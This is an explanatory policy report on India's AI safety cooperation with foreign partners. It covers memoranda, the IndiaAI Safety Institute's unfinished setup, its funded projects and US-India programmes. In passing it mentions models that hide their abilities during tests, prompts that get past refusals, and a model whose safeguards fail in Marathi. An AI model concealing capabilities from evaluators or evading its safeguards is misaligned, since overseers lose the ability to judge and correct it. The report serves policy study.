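# India's technical AI safety cooperation with foreign partners: what was announced and what was delivered

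## What counts as cooperation on AI safety, and how delivery can be checked

Technical AI safety cooperation means joint research, joint testing, sharing data or tools, and exchanging staff to find or reduce harm from AI systems. Since 2023 the Indian government has signed many memoranda and joint statements on AI with partners including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, France and Japan, as well as companies and international bodies. These texts record what the partners hoped to do when they signed. Showing that engineers later tested a model together, or that a researcher from one country worked in a laboratory in the other, requires separate evidence, which is usually harder to find than the announcement.

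India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs national AI policy. Its main programme is the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024 for five years with a budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore (about Rs 104 billion). According to IANS's *India, Sweden aim to leverage AI and emerging tech to foster innovation*, a September 2026 news agency report, the Mission's priorities include computing capacity, datasets and models, home-grown AI, applications, skills, finance for start-ups and "Safe and Trusted AI". The IndiaAI Safety Institute, which MeitY announced in January 2025, is part of the "Safe and Trusted AI" work.

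### What a signature commits a government to

A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a signed document that states what two parties intend to do together, usually without legal force or a budget. A joint statement is a text that governments issue together, normally after a meeting, listing what they have agreed or hope to do. A statement of intent promises less than an MoU. The Ministry of External Affairs' *Guidelines/SoP on the conclusion of International Treaties in India* (2017) describes it as a non-binding text for partners who want to explore working together but have not yet chosen specific areas, and adds that it "can serve as a gesture".

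Under the same guidelines, Indian practice looks at a text's contents rather than its title to decide whether it is binding. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that clarifies international law, is moving the same way. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents draft conclusions under which a clause disclaiming legal force is "normally sufficient" to show what the participants intended, though other provisions can contradict it. It cites a maritime dispute between Somalia and Kenya, in which the International Court of Justice did not treat the label "memorandum of understanding" as decisive. The draft covers states, their agencies and international organisations but not private entities, so it offers no guidance on a memorandum between the Indian government and an AI company.

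The wording of a text can help show whether it is legally binding. According to a Council of Europe table of terminology, treaties have "parties" that "shall" do things and take on "obligations", while non-binding texts have "participants" that "will" do things and make "commitments". *Australia's practice concluding less than treaty status instruments*, from the country's foreign ministry, puts joint statements in the same non-binding class as memoranda. The UK Parliament describes the commitments in memoranda as political, not legal, so a partner that does nothing loses some goodwill but cannot be taken to court over them.

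In 2026, India made it easier to sign documents that carry no binding financial commitment. Rediff's *No Cabinet Nod Needed For Some PM Visit Pacts* (2026), relaying a story in The Tribune, described new guidelines for documents that leaders sign on official visits. Ministries no longer need prior Cabinet approval for some of these documents if the foreign ministry's lawyers have vetted the text, it places no binding financial commitment on India, and its title avoids the words "treaty", "convention" and "agreement". The foreign ministry then gives the Cabinet a list of such documents every six months. Anyone checking delivery therefore has to look for the money elsewhere, in a budget or a call for proposals.

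### What AI safety institutes do

The natural partners for technical work are AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test AI models and develop ways to test them. The United Kingdom set up the first around its Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and others soon followed. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) describes them as giving governments technical expertise, helping policymakers respond to risk and evaluating models. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, had tested five models by June 2024.

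An evaluation is a structured test. Testers might give a model a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes, or try prompts meant to get past its refusals and record how often they work. They are particularly concerned with frontier models, the general-purpose systems that are among the most capable at the time.

The institutes differ in form and power. The American one sits within a standards agency, and Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre. The EU's AI Office has legal powers under the AI Act, whereas the British institute is not a regulator. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to link such bodies in a network, so they could share testing resources, exchange findings and monitor harms together. India was not among the ten, though it had signed the Bletchley declaration and joined a separate ministerial statement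 at Seoul.

### Four outputs, and two meanings of safety

Joint research means people on both sides work on the same problem and produce something from it. One example would be a paper by an Indian university and a British institute on how to detect models that hide their abilities during tests. A grant for AI that spots crop disease would not count, because its purpose isn't to make AI safer.

In a joint evaluation, two institutes agree on a set of tests, run them on the same model and compare what they find, so a panel discussion about testing does not count. For example, Indian and Japanese testers might each measure how often one chatbot gives dangerous advice in Hindi and Japanese, then reconcile their scoring.

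Data and tools count as shared when one partner gives the other something it can use, such as a collection of harmful requests in Indian languages for a foreign institute's own tests. Software that anyone can already download is a weaker example, unless the partners adapted it together.

A staff exchange requires someone to work at the other institution for a period of time, so a delegation's tour of a laboratory does not count. Most announcements are less precise about exchanges than the Ministry of External Affairs asks. The ministry says a memorandum that provides for exchanges of experts should state who is eligible, how the partners will select them and how often exchanges will take place.

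Indian agencies have made equally detailed agreements in other fields. A September 2024 memorandum between the Indian Council of Medical Research and a US institute for infectious diseases supports a research centre in Chennai and provides for joint projects, long-term assignments of scientists and the exchange of materials and data.

The meaning of "safety" is less settled. The narrow sense covers dangerous capabilities, such as help with building a biological weapon or breaking into a power grid, and loss of control, where a system pursues goals its operators did not set and they cannot reliably stop it. Indian usage also includes bias against social groups, deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people) and systems that work badly in languages other than English. Applying only the narrow sense would exclude work that Indian officials sincerely regard as safety, but the wide sense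 can be stretched to include almost any language project. Each agreement should therefore be judged separately under each sense. Even under the wide sense, the work must aim to find or reduce harm, which rules out, for example, a speech dataset built to make a product sell better in Bihar.

The two senses sometimes overlap. If a model refuses in English to explain how to make a nerve agent but complies in Marathi, it has a gap in language coverage and a dangerous capability that its safeguards failed to contain. A joint test for that fault would count as safety cooperation in both senses.

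### Five steps from promise to result

The following test applies to every agreement:

1. A named activity. "Cooperate on trustworthy AI" is too vague to check; "compare how two models handle medical questions in Tamil" is not.
2. A named body on each side that is responsible for the work.
3. Money for the activity, or a substitute such as computing time.
4. People or dates: a project team, a deadline, a meeting that took place.
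5. A public output, such as a paper, a test report, a dataset or a confirmed secondment.

These are India's own standards. In its model format for a memorandum, the Ministry of External Affairs asks for an item-by-item list of activities, a central authority on each side, a joint working group that preferably meets twice a year, and an article on finance.

Some steps are stronger evidence than others. Two governments can complete the first two on the day they sign an agreement. Funding and staff show that work has started. Only an output shows delivery, and a published result is enough even if nobody disclosed the budget.

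### Which records can show each step

Parliamentary replies can provide evidence on any of the steps, because members may ask a minister directly what became of an agreement, but some entries are more useful than others. The Ministry of External Affairs' *Mission to Achieve Viksit Bharat 2047* (2024), a written answer from November 2024, reports on memoranda from the prime minister's foreign visits, though none of the memoranda concerned AI. It gives physical progress of 80% and financial progress of 75% for a digital training centre in Bangladesh. It also reports that an Indian Institute of Technology Delhi campus in Abu Dhabi, agreed in July 2023, existed and offered degrees. But six texts signed with Saudi Arabia in October 2019 all had the same entry five years later, "Under discussion/at various stages of implementation". The entry for a memorandum on digital technologies between MeitY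 and the French economy ministry gave no status, only expected benefits. An entry that gives a figure or reports a completed project deserves trust, while the word "active" shows little more than that the text has not expired.

Budget papers are the best evidence of funding but are poor evidence of anything else. An allocation shows only planned spending, and Indian budgets don't give the actual figure until two years later. A budget line for the whole IndiaAI Mission also doesn't show how much, if any, went to work with a given foreign partner.

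Governments often publish progress statements to mark an anniversary or a return visit. The partners write these themselves and have reason to overstate their progress, so a claim of success needs support from elsewhere. The statements are more informative when compared with the original announcement. If the partners wrote that they "will" launch a project and write the same a year later, they have in effect admitted a delay.

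A call for proposals can document four of the five steps, since it normally has a subject, sponsors, a sum and a deadline. It proves that funds were on offer, but proof that anyone did the research comes later, with the list of awards and the resulting papers. Published test reports are the strongest evidence, because a reader can see which model the institutes tested, how, and with what result. They are still biased, because institutes choose what to publish and a developer that granted access may have had a say.

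### When there is no record

Cooperation may have been delivered even where no record of it can be found. Work between institutes can be confidential for good reasons, since a detailed account of how testers defeated a model's safeguards would help people who want to do the same. The Indian model format includes a clause that bars each partner from disclosing exchanged information without the other's written consent. Foreign archives do not supply the missing records. The United Kingdom does not publish its memoranda, according to the Inner Temple Library's *FAQs researching treaties*, and may not deposit them in the National Archives for many years. In Australia, the lead agency keeps the signed original, and DFAT has no central collection.

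Under this rule, there can still be evidence that a government did not deliver. Some records establish it directly, as when an official admits that a project has not begun. A lack of records can also be evidence, but its strength depends on the kind of project. A funding programme has to advertise for applicants, and ministers like to announce finished projects, so finding no trace of either is fairly strong evidence against delivery. Finding no public record of a confidential model test is only weak evidence that the test did not happen.

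The Indian government should also have its own records of what was delivered. Under the 2017 guidelines, each ministry must report to the Ministry of External Affairs at the end of each year on what it has done under its agreements and whether they are still in force. When it asks the Cabinet to approve a new memorandum, it must also attach a list of its existing ones and their status.

### A worked example: the Swedish statement of intent

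In February 2026, on the sidelines of the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the IndiaAI Mission signed a statement of intent with Business Sweden, the Swedish trade and investment promotion body. News On AIR's *India & Sweden sign Statement of Intent to enhance cooperation in AI* (2026) reported it on 25 February as a framework for developing and deploying AI. The government's summary, NeGD's *India and Sweden Deepen AI Partnership Through SITAC Framework*, also gives promoting trade and investment as a purpose.

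The named activity is the Sweden–India Technology and Artificial Intelligence Corridor, or SITAC. The Manufacturing Frontier's *India and Sweden Deepen AI Partnership Through SITAC Framework* reproduces the official release, which lists six kinds of work: conferences and workshops, exchanges between the two countries' AI "ecosystems", field visits, meetings among companies, investors, researchers and officials, a search for joint innovation platforms and investment corridors, and the promotion of AI products in both markets. The release refers in passing to "addressing associated risks" but includes no testing or safety research, so none of the activities counts as safety in either sense.

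It meets the requirement for a named body on each side, but one of those bodies is a trade promotion agency, which does not evaluate models.

Neither the release nor the Government of Sweden's *India–Sweden Joint Action Plan 2026–2030* (2026) includes a budget. A press release can omit a financial clause, so this doesn't rule out funding, but none is documented. The two governments adopted the plan that May, three months after the signing, as part of a new strategic partnership. It describes the countries as "jointly developing" the corridor but gives no date for it, although it sets 2027 for a bilateral trade and investment summit.

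In September, the IndiaAI Mission hosted a Swedish delegation in New Delhi for a dialogue under SITAC. IANS lists the participants as officials from both sides, leading Swedish companies and Indian firms such as Tata Consultancy Services and Tech Mahindra. The agenda included responsible AI, data localisation, market access and opportunities for Swedish business.

The public output so far is an official account of that meeting. By the start of December 2026, no joint paper, test, shared dataset or secondment on AI safety had appeared on the public record. Probably none exists, because the partners never announced such work and their later conduct has been commercial throughout. The Embassy of India, Sweden's *Bilateral Economic Cooperation* lists the statement under trade, near a memorandum with a maker of electric boats. In November Abrar, in *We need Indian tech talent to come to Sweden,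 says Swedish Ambassador*, asked the ambassador, Petra Menander, what would count as success at that month's technology summit in Bengaluru, where Sweden was the partner country. She hoped that even one Swedish company new to India would decide to come. The corridor may yet do well by that measure. It has no documented result as safety cooperation on either verdict, but it would be unfair to call that a broken promise.

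## The IndiaAI Safety Institute, India's intended partner for foreign institutes

The IndiaAI Safety Institute is the obvious partner for foreign AI safety institutes that want to test models or exchange staff with India. By the start of December 2026, it had a mandate and a group of related research projects, but MeitY had not publicly named a director, and officials still treated the institute's formal creation as a future step.

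### From the announcement to December 2026

In October 2024, MeitY began consulting companies, universities and others about a safety institute. The law firm Ikigai Law held a roundtable on the subject, and its account, *India's AI Safety Institute* (2025), reports a consensus that the institute should have no regulatory powers. The participants, from government, embassies, industry and academia, also wanted India to join the international network of institutes soon so that it could help shape common standards.

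The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the institute at the end of January 2025, along with more than 18,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models). IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke" model. In such a model, a central office (the hub) sets priorities and assigns work to the spokes, which here are universities, research bodies and companies working on their own premises. This lets a government start with researchers who already have jobs and laboratories, but they can't act as a single institute until someone runs the hub.

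On 9 May 2025 IndiaAI, the division that runs the Mission, invited organisations to become spokes. Each spoke would set up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell", and the institute would divide the work among the cells by expertise. IndiaAI later extended the deadline from 9 June to 9 July.

Recruitment came later, in January 2026, when Digital India Corporation (2026), the MeitY body that houses IndiaAI, advertised one assistant manager's post for the Mission's Safe and Trusted AI work. The job was to assess proposals, track milestones and write status reports. Applicants needed experience in technology policy and project management but not in machine learning or security, so filling the post would not have given the institute someone to test models.

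The advertisement for a director followed in May, with applications closing on 2 June. Digital India Corporation's *Director* (2026) lists duties that include finalising the institute's scope of work, getting the hub-and-spoke model running and recruiting researchers, engineers and policy specialists. Sixteen months after it was announced, the institute still had no director to do this work.

*India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026) paraphrased remarks by Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer, at a conference in New Delhi on 7 October. According to this paraphrase, the Mission intended to add safety projects after the institute's "formal constitution", meaning its official creation. The following month, Mint's *AI governance*, by a researcher at the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank, said efforts to "operationalize" the institute were under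 way. On 24 November, NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute*, which drew on unnamed officials, described a safety institute as "being considered".

These accounts seem to conflict with IndiaAI's call for partners, which describes the institute as already established. Most likely, the institute existed from 2025 as a programme inside the Mission but not as an organisation with its own staff and legal form. The officials NDTV cited may also have meant a stronger body that would be part of the AI law the government is planning. By the start of December 2026, there was no public record of a director's appointment or of a notification, the official notice that would create the institute. Governments normally publicise both, so the lack of any record is fairly good evidence that neither had happened.

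### A mandate for research on Indian conditions

The institute's main job is "indigenous" research: work by Indian organisations, based on Indian datasets and suited to the country's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity. The May 2025 call gave it four tasks:

- research and development on tools, benchmarks and measurement systems that reduce AI risks
- frameworks and guidelines specific to India
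- training and awareness programmes
- strengthening India's preparedness for "next-generation AI systems"

Only the last points towards frontier models, and the call did not explain it further.

The advertisement for the director's job was more specific, adding model evaluation and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) for AI systems "developed and deployed in India". Read strictly, that phrase covers only systems built in India, but it could also include foreign models used there, such as those behind ChatGPT. The difference matters to foreign institutes because the frontier models they test come from companies outside India.

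The call was open to universities, research institutions, autonomous bodies, recognised start-ups and other legal entities under Indian law, including companies, trusts and government agencies. It gave foreign institutes no role as partners or advisers, though a foreign company's Indian subsidiary could presumably have applied as an Indian legal entity. IndiaAI was recruiting the institute's own spokes, which most governments would look for at home, so the omission is weak evidence about India's willingness to work with institutes abroad. The advertisement for the director's post mentions representing the institute at international forums, but not joint tests or exchanges.

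### The thirteen projects

The IndiaAI Mission chose the first eight research projects in October 2024, three months before Vaishnaw announced the institute. The table draws on the lists from NDTV, Vator's *IndiaAI selects 8 projects to help develop safe and ethical artificial intelligence* (2024) and the government's Press Information Bureau.

| Subject | Institutions |
|---|---|
| Machine unlearning (making a trained model forget particular data) | Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur |
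| Synthetic data generation | IIT Roorkee |
| Reducing bias in health care systems | National Institute of Technology Raipur |
| Explainable and privacy-preserving AI for security | Defence Institute of Advanced Technology, Pune; Mindgraph Technology |
| Robust privacy-preserving machine learning | Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology, Delhi; Telecommunication Engineering Center |
| Nishpaksh, tools for assessing a model's fairness | Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology, Delhi; Telecommunication Engineering Center |
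| ParakhAI, a toolkit for auditing algorithms with public participation | Civic Data Labs |
| Track-LLM, a framework for AI governance testing | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham; Telecommunication Engineering Center |

The Mission was funding projects such as Nishpaksh, whose team is to develop a certification process with three steps: assessing the risk that a system is biased, working out the metrics, and testing the system for bias in an Indian context.

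The Press Information Bureau's *Opportunity for Indian Academic and R&D Institutes, Startups, Autonomous bodies & Companies* (2024) announced a second call that December. The call drew more than 400 proposals. A committee chose five, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). Three detect deepfakes: Saakshya, from IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras; AI Vishleshak, which works on combined audio and video; and a system from IIT Kharagpur that detects fake voices in real time. The five brought the total to thirteen projects in October 2025. Vaishnaw gave Parliament the same number in July 2026, and Shrivastava repeated it in October, so the total had not grown in a year. Business Standard's *Govt to support 20 indigenous sovereign AI models under IndiaAI Mission* reports that the minister's list of subjects also included AI forensics, risk assessment and the security of generative AI.

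Nearly all of this counts as safety work in the broad sense used in India. Less of it addresses dangerous capabilities or loss of control, although machine unlearning could help if a developer used it to remove hazardous knowledge from a model.

None of the thirteen projects has a documented foreign partner. Every institution in the first round is Indian, and the Mission addressed the second call to Indian organisations, so a foreign institute could not have led one.

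The official counts also don't show what the projects have produced. Vaishnaw's reply described them as "selected", and the effectiveness of this and related work "remains to be assessed", according to the Mint article. Selection meets the first two of the five steps and suggests that funding followed, but the project lists describe aims, not released tools or papers.

### Chaudhuri on testing and Vatsa on benchmarks

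Rudra Chaudhuri, a vice president at an initiative of the Observer Research Foundation, argued in the Hindustan Times on 1 October 2026 that India needed a working institute immediately. His main complaint was that no Indian body, public or private, was dedicated solely to testing the models that reach Indian users and publishing independent assessments. He wrote that officials and executives constantly asked whether a given model was safe for India and worked in Indian languages.

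He gives three further reasons. The armed forces need testing they can trust, because the company that sold a military system should not be the only one to vet it. International bodies and AI companies are already writing standards, and India will have little influence over them without measurements of its own. India also has a brief opportunity to become the first trusted country in the Global South to set benchmarks for developing countries, whose languages and risks people in London and San Francisco tend to overlook.

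Some Indian bodies already do part of this work. The health ministry launched a benchmarking platform for medical AI in February 2026, and CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, issued guidelines for auditing the security of AI systems that November. Prokerala's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* reports that an Indian member of parliament told a UN committee in October that the country had developed its own framework for evaluating military AI. But a framework needs people to apply it, and the health platform covers only one sector. Chaudhuri's claim holds because he limited it to bodies whose only job is testing models.

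Ayush quotes Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, as telling the October conference that India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark". A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models. Vatsa added that scientific models do not use benchmarks developed independently in India.

Taken literally, Vatsa's first claim is wrong if safety includes social bias. In 2024, a team led from IIT Bombay (Sahoo, Kulkarni, Asad and colleagues) published *IndiBias*, a benchmark in English and Hindi that measures whether language models favour stereotypes about caste, religion, gender and other traits. The team adapted part of it from an American dataset, so it could be argued that India did not develop it independently. It also does not test for dangerous capabilities, so it does not refute Vatsa's claim if he meant safety in the narrow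 sense. His point about use is separate, because a benchmark can exist for years without any major developer reporting scores on it.

Chaudhuri says that work on "India-first" benchmarks is under way but that their usefulness depends on the institution that can test against them. A working institute could run *IndiBias* or a successor on each new model and publish the scores, whereas a university team usually moves on to other work after publishing its paper.

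### What a foreign institute needs from a counterpart

Joint testing requires staff on both sides who can write tests, run them and settle disagreements over scoring. In January 2025 the Indian institute had none of its own. The partner cells that IndiaAI sought that summer would have supplied some. Chaudhuri later wrote that the scheme had "drawn a range of proposals", but that does not show that the ministry had chosen anyone. The 2026 advertisements were for a project manager and a director. No public record shows that the institute had hired a testing team by the start of December 2026.

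A counterpart also needs at least the legal authority to sign an agreement and keep a partner's information confidential. It doesn't necessarily need the power to regulate, which the British institute also lacks. The IndiaAI Mission could sign agreements, as it did with Business Sweden in February 2026, but the safety institute had no documented legal standing of its own at any of these dates. A new law might provide it. Hindustan Times' *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach* reports that on 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. Officials were still vetting the paper in late November, according to NDTV, and other ministries and then the public would have to comment before anyone drafted a bill.

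The Mission's shared computing pool grew from about 18,000 GPUs at the January 2025 announcement to more than 45,000 by June 2026, so computing power was never the obvious shortage. Start-ups, researchers and institutions use the pool through cloud companies. Safety testers may need far fewer chips but much tighter control over them. A developer that shares an unreleased model will want to know who could copy it, and testers who find a way past its safeguards must protect their notes. None of the announcement, the call for partners or the advertisement for a director sets aside secure computing for this work.

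The last requirement is a contact point who answers letters and can commit the institute to a date. In January 2025 that person was presumably Abhishek Singh, the Mission's chief executive and a senior MeitY official. The call for partners that May gave a single ministry email address, whose name suggested that it belonged to a fellow working on the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum. Singh later left MeitY, and his post at the Mission stayed vacant until June 2026. Hindustan Times' *India AI Mission gets new CEO* reports that his successor, Saurabh Vijay, took the post as an additional charge while running the national identity authority. Asianet Newsable's *IndiaAI Mission appoints Saurabh Vijay as CEO, Sudeep as COO* (2026) reports that Shrivastava became chief operating officer at the same time, while also serving as a joint secretary at MeitY. Foreign officials could then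 approach senior people at the Mission, but the safety institute had no publicly named head.

### Could universities do the job instead?

For joint research, shared data and staff exchanges, foreign institutes probably don't have to wait for India to set up the hub, because Indian universities already have the researchers. The Indian design leaves most of the technical work to the spokes anyway, and Singapore's institute is itself a university centre. A British or Japanese institute could agree a project with IIT Madras, pay for a doctoral student's stay and publish the resulting dataset.

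It is weaker for joint tests of frontier models, especially unreleased ones. When a developer gives a government institute early access under a confidentiality agreement, that access doesn't automatically extend to a foreign university, so each university would need its own permission. A university also can't commit the Indian government to a testing method or decide how the government will use the results. Without a hub, a foreign partner would have to find the right groups and negotiate with each separately.

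CERT-In, another government body, filled part of this gap within weeks of the institute's announcement. Asianet Newsable's *Govt aware of AI-enabled cyber threats, taking steps* reports that in February 2025 it co-signed a report on AI and cyber risk from France's national cybersecurity agency. It also ran ten exercises in June and July 2026 on cyber threats from frontier AI, with 1,470 participants from 345 organisations. The French report involved no joint testing, and the exercises trained defenders without evaluating a model. But CERT-In had staff, a minister who answered to Parliament for its work and a record of dealing with foreign agencies, so a foreign institute interested in AI-enabled hacking had a possible Indian counterpart throughout.

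## The United States: from the 2023 technology initiative to Pax Silica

In January 2023, the United States and India promised to work together on trustworthy AI, two years before MeitY announced its safety institute. The two governments' agencies went on to fund dozens of joint research projects, but the official announcements do not identify any of them as AI safety research. By 2026, the agreements between the two countries were mainly about chips, energy and investment.

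### What iCET promised

Joe Biden and Narendra Modi announced the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET) in May 2022. It covered jet engines, semiconductors, space and telecoms as well as AI. The two countries' national security advisers led the first meeting, in Washington on 31 January 2023. Senior MeitY officials attended, as did the director of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, so people who could fund joint work were involved from the start.

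The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) on the meeting promised "common standards and benchmarks for trustworthy AI". The two governments would pursue these by coordinating on standards that many groups had agreed on and that reflected democratic values. The fact sheet also announced a research partnership between NSF and Indian science agencies that included AI, and said the White House would work with Congress to lower barriers to exporting supercomputing technology to India.

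The promise on benchmarks came closest to technical safety cooperation, because a shared benchmark could have led to joint tests. But "standards" can also mean general guidance on how companies should manage risk, and the fact sheet did not name a benchmark, a responsible body or a deadline. Nobody could check whether the governments had kept the promise, so it fails the first of the five steps from promise to result.

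Modi's state visit in June 2023 produced a longer text, the White House's *Joint Statement from the United States and India* (2023). In it, the leaders acknowledged "significant risks" from AI and committed to collaborating on trustworthy and responsible AI, including generative AI. This was meant to advance AI education and workforce programmes, promote commercial opportunities, and reduce discrimination and bias. Of these aims, only reducing bias counts as safety, and only in the broad sense common in India. Dangerous capabilities and loss of control do not appear. In the same paragraph, the leaders welcomed Google's investment plans and its work on models for more than 100 Indian languages.

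The advisers had expected to meet again in New Delhi later in 2023. Their deputies held a review there that December, but the advisers did not meet until June 2024. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet* (2024) no longer included the promise on benchmarks. It lists dozens of items, from lithium mining to astronaut training, but none on trustworthy AI or model evaluation. Its AI items included a forthcoming list of winners from a competition called "Quantum Technologies and AI for Transforming Lives". Two others were military. Experts had exchanged views on AI at a defence dialogue in May, and an American and an Indian company had developed an AI product to help commanders follow events across a battlefield. As the fact sheet describes them, neither was safety research.

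The same document does report promises that the governments kept. In June 2023, for example, the United States pledged its best efforts to help the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, an Indian government research body, join an American institute for exchanging information on supercomputing. A year later the White House listed the Indian centre as a member. If officials had produced a common AI benchmark, they would have had good reason to list that too, so its absence is fairly good evidence that they had not produced one by June 2024.

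In October 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported considerable scepticism in both countries about the future of iCET as a whole. Many people thought the 2023 joint statement's wide scope helped the relationship, but that the statement set more goals than the governments had the capacity to meet. Trustworthy AI had a further disadvantage because no agency in either country had publicly taken responsibility for it.

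### How the research funding worked

Research was the part of iCET that had funding. NSF signed one arrangement with India's Department of Science and Technology (DST) and another with MeitY, and invited proposals under each.

NSF's *Special Guidelines for Submitting Collaborative Proposals* describe how the DST programme worked. An American and an Indian researcher wrote a single proposal explaining what each would do. NSF's reviewers judged it against every other proposal in the same funding round, while DST checked that the Indian researchers were eligible and had a real part in the work. If the proposal succeeded, NSF funded the American team and DST the Indian one.

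Neither call named AI safety as a subject, but safety researchers could have applied. The DST programme covered "secure and trustworthy computing", which could include a study of how attackers get a language model to ignore its safeguards. The MeitY programme was narrower. Under guidelines with the same title, NSF and MeitY invited work on semiconductors, communication systems, cyber-security, green technologies and intelligent transport. A team studying attacks on AI models might have fitted under cyber-security.

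In their June 2023 statement, the leaders said that NSF and MeitY would bring "fresh funding" to joint projects, but according to both calls, NSF had no separate funds for them. American researchers with Indian partners had to compete against colleagues without them. Good proposals still won, but the governments had no reserved budget to ensure that any of the winners worked on trustworthy AI.

### The awards, and how many concerned safety

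Between 2022 and 2024, India and the United States announced 75 research awards in emerging technology. The table combines NSF's *Facilitating US-India bilateral research collaborations* with the *Joint Fact Sheet* that the Indian prime minister's office published when Modi met Biden in September 2024.

| Programme | Awards | Money | Subjects named |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF supplements for work with Indian innovation hubs, 2022 | 35 | $2.8 million for the American side | AI, data science, edge computing (processing data near where devices collect it) |
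| NSF and DST, 2024 | 11 | Over $5 million from both sides | Telecommunications, connected vehicles, machine learning |
| NSF and MeitY, 2024 | 12 | Nearly $10 million from both sides | Semiconductors, communications, green technologies, intelligent transport |
| US-India Science and Technology Endowment Fund, 2024 | 17 | No total given with the awards | AI and quantum technologies |

iCET deserves little credit for the largest group. Biden and Modi welcomed 35 joint research projects in June 2023, but NSF had announced 35 awards with the Indian hubs the previous August, before it signed the new arrangement with DST. These appear to be the same projects, and the $2.8 million appears to be their American funding. NSF had called for the proposals in February 2022, three months before the leaders announced iCET. The awards were also small. They added an international partner to research already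 under way, at an average of about $80,000 each on the American side.

The 11 awards with DST were most likely announced twice, so they are easy to double-count. The White House announced a first group worth nearly $5 million in June 2024, and the leaders announced 11 awards worth slightly more that September, with almost the same list of subjects.

The call for proposals for the MeitY awards had five subjects, but the leaders' summary of the 12 winners lists only four. It omits cyber-security, the subject under which work on attacking or defending AI models would have fitted best. It may be that no cyber-security project won, or that the summary left one out.

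The endowment fund's 17 awards probably came from the $2 million programme that the leaders welcomed in June 2023. That programme paid for developing AI and quantum technologies and bringing them to market, although a company could in principle have won an award for a tool that detects deepfakes.

The summaries give the projects' subjects but not their titles, so it is unknown how many of the 75 concerned safety. "Machine learning" could cover a study of why models fail on unfamiliar data, and "connected vehicles" could include work to prevent perception errors in self-driving cars. Either might count as safety research in the broad sense. In the summaries, neither government presented safety as a purpose of the funding.

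Someone could establish how many projects concerned safety, and whether any had shared a useful tool, by tracing their titles and papers. The guidelines required proposal titles to begin with "NSF-DST:" or "NSF-MeitY:" and researchers to acknowledge both agencies in any resulting paper. Each team also had to plan how it would share and archive its data, which for the DST projects included software. As joint research, the programmes clearly got past the signing stage, with named subjects, responsible agencies, money and project teams.

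### TRUST and its fellowship

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. When Modi visited him the following month, the two leaders announced TRUST, short for Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology. Carnegie India's *India-U.S. Emerging Technologies Working Group* describes TRUST as building on iCET.

The main AI promise under TRUST was a roadmap for speeding up the construction of AI infrastructure in India, which the leaders wanted by the end of 2025. Such a roadmap deals with obstacles like finance and electricity supply, so publishing it would have been a sign of progress on data centres but not on safety cooperation. NDTV's detailed report on the AI agreement that followed in February 2026 covers the same subjects and does not mention a finished roadmap. This is only weak evidence that the governments missed their deadline, since a report on a new agreement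 would not necessarily mention earlier documents.

TRUST later added a programme closer to a staff exchange. In September 2026 the American ambassador to India, Sergio Gor, launched the TRUST Fellowship in Bengaluru. According to IANS's *US Ambassador Sergio Gor launches TRUST Fellowship for collaboration on critical technologies* (2026), American postdoctoral researchers and early-career faculty will receive stipends for 12-month research projects with Indian institutions. The fields include AI, semiconductors, quantum computing and biotechnology.

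The money comes from two Indian philanthropists, Kris Gopalakrishnan of Pratithi Investments and Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw of Mazumdar-Shaw Philanthropy. The partner institutions are the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru and the Manipal Academy of Higher Education. The announced scheme would bring people to India but has no places for Indian researchers in American laboratories, so it would not let an Indian evaluator learn how American testers examine a frontier model.

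The fellowship could still support safety research. For example, an American fellow at IIT Madras could spend a year on the Saakshya deepfake detection project, which would count as a staff exchange on safety in the broad sense. But safety is not among the fellowship's stated purposes, so this would depend on a fellow choosing the subject.

Gor said the programme would begin that month. The announcement did not name any fellows or give the number of places. It shows only that the programme was planned. Only a list of fellows or a notice from a host institution would show that someone had started work.

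### Gor's "tangible results"

At the same reception, Gor described a partnership "delivering tangible results for both our nations". The fellowship he had just launched is a reasonable test of that claim because it is more specific than most of what came before it.

The fellowship has a defined activity, a 12-month research project, and three responsible institutions in India. The US embassy launched it, but the announcement does not name an American university or laboratory as a partner. It has funders, though the amount is not public, and it had a start date. The scheme had not yet begun, so no public output could be expected. As a general research exchange, the fellowship was well planned but undelivered in September 2026. As safety cooperation, it fails at the first step because none of its named activities is about safety.

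Gor was using a different measure. IANS quotes him promising more American exports and jobs from an expanded office in Bengaluru that helps American companies sell in southern India. He also pointed to recent joint space missions. The partnership may well have produced such results, but Gor claimed none in AI safety. His remarks are mainly evidence of what the embassy was trying to achieve.

### The AI Opportunity Partnership and Pax Silica

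On 20 February 2026 India and the United States signed the AI Opportunity Partnership. India signed the Pax Silica declaration the same day, joining an American-led effort to secure the supply chains that AI depends on. NDTV reports that the partnership builds on Pax Silica's principles and has three pillars: regulation that favours innovation, the physical infrastructure behind AI, and private enterprise.

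On regulation, the governments said they would support rules that encourage investment and let companies grow quickly. NDTV's summary mentions testing, but only by "builders, coders, creators, and platforms", who should be free to test, deploy and expand their products. A start-up that tries out a medical chatbot on patients is testing in this sense. A safety institute would evaluate whether the chatbot gives dangerous advice, and could report findings the company did not like. The summary adds that all this should happen "while maintaining security and trust", but does not describe how anyone would check.

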